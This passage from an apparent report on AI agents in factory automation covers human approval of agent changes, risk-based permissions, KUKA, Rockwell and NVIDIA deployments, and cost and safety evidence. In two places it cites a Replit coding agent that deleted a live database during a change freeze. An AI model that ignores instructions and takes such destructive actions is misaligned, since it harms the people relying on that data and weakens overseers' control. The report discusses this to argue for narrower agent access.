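A review of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Many of those experiments involved joint decisions rather than a veto over dangerous actions, so the review doesn't show that human approval is useless. But a company can't assume an approver will improve the result, and should test the approver with deliberately faulty programs, as it would any other check.

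### Blame without control

Critics go further and argue that approval can protect the company more than the public. They call the person who approves a "moral crumple zone", because that person absorbs the blame for a system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The engineer in the gripper case fits this description. After the accident, the log would show that the engineer had approved the change, but the screen had no information about the pressure switch, the engineer had four minutes to decide, and refusing would have meant explaining to a manager why the faster cycle had to wait.

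Removing the approval step would not solve this, because the blame might move to whoever set up the agents. Li and colleagues argue that approvers need adequate evidence, time and authority. For this change, that would include a comparison of the old and new programs that highlights the removed safety condition, access to the manual, and the right to refuse without having to prove that the program is wrong.

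### Approval by risk and limits on authority

Engineers can give dangerous changes more time if they stop approving harmless ones. A possible division for the gripper cell is:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read data, draft a program or run a simulation | The agent |
| Change speeds within limits that the integrator has tested | The agent, with an ordinary program enforcing the limits |
| Change a condition that starts or stops a movement | A named engineer, after a test on the real cell |
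| Change a safety function or its settings | A safety engineer; agents have no access |

The weak point is sorting the changes by risk. The fatal change in this case looked like a harmless gain in speed, and an agent would probably have rated it low-risk. Ordinary software should therefore do the sorting, by comparing the old and new programs and sending the engineer every change to a movement condition.

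The sorting also has to work when an agent ignores its instructions. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. An agent without the database password can't delete anything in it, even if it ignores an instruction to leave the database alone. In the plant, each agent should have access only to the machines and functions its job requires, and its permission should expire when the job ends.

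Li and colleagues also work out how often to check a long task. If each step is correct with probability p, and a stretch of work should be free of errors with probability τ, the longest stretch between checks is

L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With p = 95% and τ = 50%, that is 13 steps. Requiring the stretch to be error-free 90% of the time reduces it to two.

Their example shows that frequent checks don't always help. For a task of 100 steps, they assume that each check corrects 99% of wrong results. The chance that at least one of eight checks leaves a wrong result uncorrected is then up to 3.8%, compared with 1.0% for a single check at the end. But this assumes a reviewer can repair mistakes from 100 steps as easily as from 13. If the final check corrected only 80% of wrong results, it would fail about 20% of the time. Checks along the way are therefore worthwhile mainly because shorter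 stretches are easier to review, and because some actions can't wait for a final check.

### An owner for each handoff

Every handoff also needs a person who is responsible for it. For the signal between the gripper and the lift, this might be a controls engineer who decides what the signal means and which document proves it, and who must approve any change to it. The engineer would be responsible for the signal's definition but not for every message about it, so the work wouldn't grow with the number of messages. If the agents then removed the pressure switch, the change would go to the engineer, who would know why the switch was there.

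The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a more elaborate version for companies that develop general-purpose models. They have to make people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about a risk, and give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. A plant could borrow the scheme. The controls engineer would own the signal, maintenance staff would watch for slipping parts, an engineer from another department would audit the checks, and the plant's management would oversee them all.

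Having an owner at each handoff takes up some of the time that agents were supposed to save, especially when the owner is on holiday or works for another company. A handoff between companies needs an owner on each side and a contract that requires each to tell the other about changes. Reed Smith similarly advises companies to settle who is responsible for safety-related updates and who can obtain the information needed to defend a claim. If the platform vendor had been required to announce its shorter summaries, the plant operator could have tested them before the agents worked on the lift.

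## What industrial deployments have shown

Reports from working plants could show whether agents do better than engineers using their ordinary tools, which most benchmarks don't show. Such reports are still rare in the research literature, and many of the figures published elsewhere come from companies that sell agents.

### Mostly prototypes

Henkel and colleagues screened 2,341 publications from 2020 onwards and kept the 88 that described a concrete industrial system in which a language model or similar model made decisions. They rated each system on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which shows how close a technology is to routine use.

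| Levels | Stage | What it would mean for the gripper cell | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Basic principle to proof of concept | An agent writes one plausible gripper program | 14 (15.9%) |
| 4 to 6 | Laboratory validation to demonstration | Agents run a training cell or a realistic simulation | 66 (75.0%) |
| 7 to 9 | Prototype in real operation to routine use | Agents program or supervise a cell on a production line | 8 (9.1%) |

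Fewer than eight of these systems may be in routine use, since a prototype is enough for level 7. The systems may not be in factories either, since only 19 of the 88 publications are about controlling production and many of the others deal with power grids, cloud computing or chip design. Henkel and colleagues often had to infer the level from how the developers had tested a system.

The count is also more than a year old, as the search took place on 8 September 2025. The field was still very young then, with 80 of the 88 publications dating from 2024 or 2025. Henkel and colleagues add that companies might not publish their working systems, either to protect confidential information or because engineers gain little from writing a paper once a system is past the prototype stage.

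### From planning to assistance

Henkel and colleagues compared their findings with an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents and found a shift from planning production towards helping people and monitoring equipment.

However, the percentages in this comparison seem to have different bases. For the newer agents, they are shares of all the purposes counted and add up to about 100%. For the older agents, they add up to 105%, so they are probably shares of publications, which can have several purposes each. The last column of the table therefore shows the newer figures recalculated as shares of the 88 publications.

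| Purpose | Older agents | Newer agents, as published | Newer agents, share of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting users | 0% | 30.9% | 81% |
| Improving processes | 3.4% | 16.1% | 42% |
| Monitoring | 8.5% | 15.7% | 41% |
| Diagnosing faults | 13.6% | 10.4% | 27% |
| Control | 15.3% | 10.0% | 26% |
| Planning | 35.6% | 6.5% | 17% |
| Scheduling | 15.3% | 4.8% | 13% |
| Dispatching | 13.6% | 4.3% | 11% |

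On this basis, the shift towards assistance and monitoring is real, and planning has fallen by half. But scheduling and dispatching have fallen only slightly, and control and fault diagnosis have become more common.

Agents in these systems almost never negotiate, perhaps partly because there are usually few of them. Henkel and colleagues suggest that planning declined because language models are unreliable, and they consider conventional algorithms better at well-defined calculations such as scheduling. Assistance is also a safer place to start, since a person can reject a bad suggestion before a machine acts on it.

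### The time saving at KUKA

KUKA has built a version of the gated agent from *SemaPLC* into its engineering software. According to reports from several internal projects, the agent cut PLC development time by an average of 45%. Programming and debugging the PLCs for a typical custom project takes about one person-month. If that is 160 hours, the saving is about 72 hours.

This is more useful than most benchmarks because it apparently compares engineers using an agent with the same company's usual way of working. But it involves a single agent inside a checking program, so it isn't evidence for a team of agents.

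The researchers, most of whom work for KUKA or its owner, Midea, leave out much of what a reader would need to judge the 45% figure. They don't give the number of projects, the spread of results or how engineers recorded their time. The baseline could be similar past projects or an estimate of how long the work would have taken without the agent. The researchers also don't say whether the 45% includes time spent reviewing the agent's code, or how many errors turned up during commissioning.

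The 45% figure is also slightly ambiguous, because it is a reduction in time in the body of the paper but an improvement in efficiency in the abstract. If the abstract means 45% more output per hour, the reduction in time would be only 31%.

One engineer describes a customer who requested a full set of PLC programs the day before a holiday, with commissioning to follow after the holiday. The team expected to work overtime but finished the code in one day. The engineer's account ends before commissioning, so the code had not yet run on the customer's machines.

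KUKA's engineers run two DeepSeek models on the company's own computers, which keeps customers' code and requirements in-house. In the benchmark of plant projects, these models scored 54 and 57 out of 100 for correct behaviour when the program ran. If KUKA's projects are similar, its engineers still have a lot to correct, so a 45% saving would be impressive.

### Rockwell's FactoryTalk Conductor

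In October, Rockwell Automation (2026) introduced FactoryTalk Conductor, a platform that coordinates agents and engineering software. An engineer describes a task in ordinary language, and the platform brings together the programs and agents the task needs. *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists the Rockwell programs the platform will connect first, including a tool for writing PLC programs, an emulated controller and a 3D simulator. For the gripper cell, this would cover the work from writing the program to virtual commissioning, which an engineer now does by moving files between tools. Customers can add their own agents and choose their language models.

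The platform isn't on sale yet. It is expected in the first quarter of 2027, and Rockwell has not disclosed a price, according to EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026). In the demonstration, announced by the companies on 3 December, an agent wrote PLC code on a local computer without sending plant data to an outside cloud. Security software limited the agent to approved files, systems and network addresses, and could log any attempt to reach others.

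These controls limit where the agent can act but don't ensure that it writes good code. An agent with permission to edit the gripper program could still add a half-second timer. The companies reported no results for code quality, safety checks, delay or productivity. Nothing in the demonstration suggested that code goes to a live controller automatically, so an engineer presumably still has to load it. Neither Lagonsin nor EconoTimes reports which other steps need an engineer's approval.

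Before this year's Hannover trade fair, Rockwell Automation also announced an engineering workflow in which agents help with factory design, programming and testing. It expected to start selling the workflow in May. The company promised less rework and faster decisions but gave no figures.

### NVIDIA's factory blueprint

NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint is a reference design that developers can use to build their own system. Its orchestrator, called a factory manager agent, connects to a plant's data and directs specialist agents. NVIDIA (2026) gives an example from a line that makes circuit boards:

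1. An automatic camera inspection flags a board.
2. An inspection agent looks at the board again.
3. A transport agent sends a robot to take the board to the rework station.
4. A diagnostic agent analyses the line's data over time to find the cause.
5. The system produces a report with the evidence and a recommended correction.

In this example, the agents send the board for rework on their own but only recommend a change to the line. NVIDIA demonstrated the transport agent with simulated robots. In a real plant, developers decide which actions an operator must review, so two factories using the same blueprint could differ greatly in what their agents may do without review. In November, the blueprint was available only through an early access programme.

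NVIDIA also describes agents for Siemens's electronics factory in Erlangen, which makes more than a thousand products a year. When a rush order arrives, the agents simulate ways to fit it in, weighing costs, existing orders, supplies and the set-up of each production line. NVIDIA says this could cut costs by "up to 20%", but that figure is only an upper limit.

### Forecasts and results from factories

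In June, NVIDIA named four Taiwanese companies, Advantech, Foxconn, Pegatron and Wistron, as the first manufacturers to deploy agents based on the blueprint. The table lists figures from three of them and from a system for the computer parts maker Cooler Master. The last row is from a separate NVIDIA account of a single agent at Pegatron.

| Company | What the agents do | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
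| Foxconn | Hundreds of agents give managers answers and action plans alongside live production | 80% improvement in the time to find root causes, 15% higher labour productivity, 10% lower machine failure rate | Projected |
| Pegatron | An orchestrator coordinates transport, inspection and work instructions | 15% lower cost of spare equipment | Estimated |
| Advantech | An orchestrator manages air conditioning and lighting through specialist agents | 10% less energy | Projected |
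| Cooler Master | An orchestrator links camera inspection with agents that build inspection models | 99.6% of defects found, 78% fewer missed, three times the inspection capacity | Stated as achieved |
| Pegatron | One agent watches assembly and alerts workers to mistakes | 67% lower defect rate, 7% lower labour cost per line | Stated as achieved |

The two results that NVIDIA reports as achieved come from visual inspection, a bounded task with a fairly clear right answer. At Pegatron, the agent detects a missing screw and a worker puts it in, which is close to single-task automation.

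The Cooler Master figures also look less dramatic when combined. If the new system misses 0.4% of defects and that is 78% fewer than before, the old one missed only about 1.8%, assuming both figures describe the same defects. NVIDIA doesn't give the rate of false alarms, which matters because a system that rejected every part would find 100% of defects.

None of these figures comes with a comparison group. If a factory installs new cameras, retrains its workers and adds an agent in the same year, a before-and-after comparison can't show how much the agent contributed. NVIDIA also doesn't compare the agents with conventional inspection or energy-management software, which could have produced some of the same savings.

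Advantech's deployment is the clearest case of agents acting on their own in a working factory. The task is also low risk, because a mistake with the air conditioning makes a room too warm and somebody can correct it. Success there would be weak evidence that the same agents could control a lift.

### How much plants leave to agents

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, divide industrial agents into five levels:

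1. The agent helps with searches, calculations and reports, while a person sets the goal and makes the decisions.
2. It completes a well-defined task within set limits and needs a person when something unexpected happens.
3. It handles a whole area of work, such as fault diagnosis.
4. It works across several processes.
5. It also improves itself.

Ren and colleagues judge that industrial use of agents is still at an early stage and often relies on workflows that people defined in advance. They consider agents still limited in core tasks such as process control.

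The available examples fit this assessment. Lim (2026), in *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how*, describes technicians in Singapore who consult an assistant trained on experienced workers' knowledge, production data and machine manuals. That assistant would be at level 1. KUKA's agent would be at level 2, since it writes and tests code within limits before an engineer commissions it. NVIDIA's factory manager is intended to reach level 4, but most of its reported benefits are still forecasts.

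Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) describes another group of agents, for power and water plants. Emerson claims the agents help operators resolve problems faster, so people remain involved there too.

Broad figures on AI use don't show how much autonomy companies allow. Lagonsin cites a Rockwell report in which a third of manufacturing operations were already "AI-augmented". That term could cover both a camera that spots scratches and an agent that changes a PLC program.

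*Before The Robot Arrives* (Saifoulline, 2026) recommends a narrower role for factory agents than many vendors plan. Saifoulline argues that a useful agent helps engineers find out what could go wrong before they install a machine, but doesn't approve the installation. This role would suit the gripper cell well, where an agent could search the manuals for the meaning of "gripper closed" and suggest tests. If it missed a problem, the engineer would be no worse off than before, provided they didn't relax the usual checks.

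### What agents cost to run

Model use is often a minor cost in engineering work. With one of its models, SemaPLC used about 129,000 tokens for each section of plant code. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that is $1.29 per section, or about $65 for a project with 50 sections. A team of agents that used four times as many tokens would add about $200, which is equivalent to two hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Token use is therefore a weak argument against using a team for this kind of work.

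Continuous operation, however, can be expensive. If an agent checks each of forty cells once a minute and uses 5,000 tokens per check, it uses 288 million tokens a day, which costs about $1 million a year at the same price. A conventional alarm that calls the agent only when something looks wrong would avoid most of that cost. Companies can also run models on their own computers, as KUKA does, but then they pay for hardware and maintenance even when the computers are idle.

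Delay also matters more in operation than in engineering. SemaPLC's typical time per section of plant code ranged from 25 seconds to 23 minutes, depending on the model. An engineer can do other work in the meantime, but 23 minutes is too long to leave a production line stopped for lack of instructions.

The cost of integration is harder to estimate. Henkel and colleagues list recurring difficulties, such as converting simulation and design data into text for a model, dependence on particular vendors, and inconsistent interfaces between layers of automation. Agents also misuse tools or produce plans that won't run, which means more checking and retries. Henkel and colleagues think the engineering needed to make a model's actions reliable limits many systems more than the model itself does.

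Companies also have to repeat their testing. The SemaPLC paper warns that different controller timing, signal delays or vendor tools require new validation, so a company can't test the agent once and assume it will work at every site. Upgrading the language model would be another reason to test again.

### A break-even example

The net benefit of an agent on one project is

B = h(S − R) − M − F/n − qC

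Only the 45% saving and the person-month in the following table come from KUKA. The 160 hours and all the other values are assumptions for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Cost of an engineer's hour | $100 |
| S | Hours of programming and debugging saved | 72, or 45% of 160 |
| R | Extra hours of review and testing | 24 |
| M | Cost of models and computers per project | $1,000 |
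| F | One-time cost of integrating the agent | $60,000 |
| n | Number of projects that share this cost | 30 |
| C | Cost of an error that reaches the plant | $20,000 |
| q | Increase in the chance of such an error | Unknown |

Engineers save 48 hours, worth $4,800, even after the time spent on extra review. Models and computers cost $1,000 and integration costs $2,000, which leaves $1,800. The agent therefore pays for itself as long as it raises the chance of a costly error by less than 9 percentage points.

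The result depends heavily on how much review the agent's work needs and how much damage an error can do. The last two columns of this table show how much the chance of an error can rise before the company loses money.

| Extra review | Benefit before errors | If an error costs $20,000 | If an error costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,200 | 21 points | 2.1 points |
| 24 hours | $1,800 | 9 points | 0.9 points |
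| 42 hours | $0 | 0 points | 0 points |

The first row applies if KUKA's 45% already includes review time, and the other rows apply if it doesn't. The researchers don't disclose what they counted, so it is unclear which applies.

If review takes 24 extra hours and errors do not increase, a company needs at least 16 projects to recover the cost of integration. A small engineering firm might do better to buy an agent that already connects to the firm's tools.

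A company can measure time saved with a few dozen projects, but detecting a small change in the rate of rare errors takes far more. If 5% of projects normally have an error that costs $200,000, a rise to 5.9% would wipe out the benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the company would need about 10,000 projects with the agent and 10,000 without it. It would learn more by planting faults to test the agent's checks and the engineers' review.

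The agent could also reduce errors. If its tests caught mistakes that engineers usually miss and lowered the chance of a $20,000 error by 5 percentage points, each project would save another $1,000 on average. Finishing early may also be worth more than the hours saved, as it was for the KUKA team before the holiday. But saved hours reduce costs only if the engineers have other useful work to do.

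### Accidents and abandoned projects

The SemaPLC paper and NVIDIA's launch announcement mention no accidents caused by agents, extra downtime or abandoned projects. This is only weak evidence that the systems are safe.

Low use alone could explain a lack of reported accidents. Only eight of the 88 publications described a system in or near operation, and Rockwell's platform isn't on sale yet. Even if 100 plants had run agents for a year without a serious accident, the true rate could be as high as 3% per plant per year, at 95% confidence.

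Failures are probably underreported too. A vendor has little reason to publicise a customer's failed trial, and a manufacturer can abandon one quietly. Confidentiality keeps successful systems out of journals, and it applies at least as much to failures. In Europe, the new duty to report serious incidents involving AI in machinery isn't due to apply until August 2028.

An accident report may also omit the agent's role. When Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, the damage clearly came from software. But if an agent's program raises a lift too soon, the plant's records may show only a dropped part and a worn gripper. If the agent only gave advice, investigators may blame the technician who followed it.

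Some of the apparent safety may be real, because most of these agents advise people or prepare work for them, and conventional controllers still run the machines. To find out how much of it is real, a plant would have to record every program change, who or what made it, and whether it led to a stop, a defect or an injury. The records would have to include harmless changes, because a plant can't calculate a failure rate from the failures alone. It could then compare the rates for agents and engineers, after allowing for the difficulty of the work.
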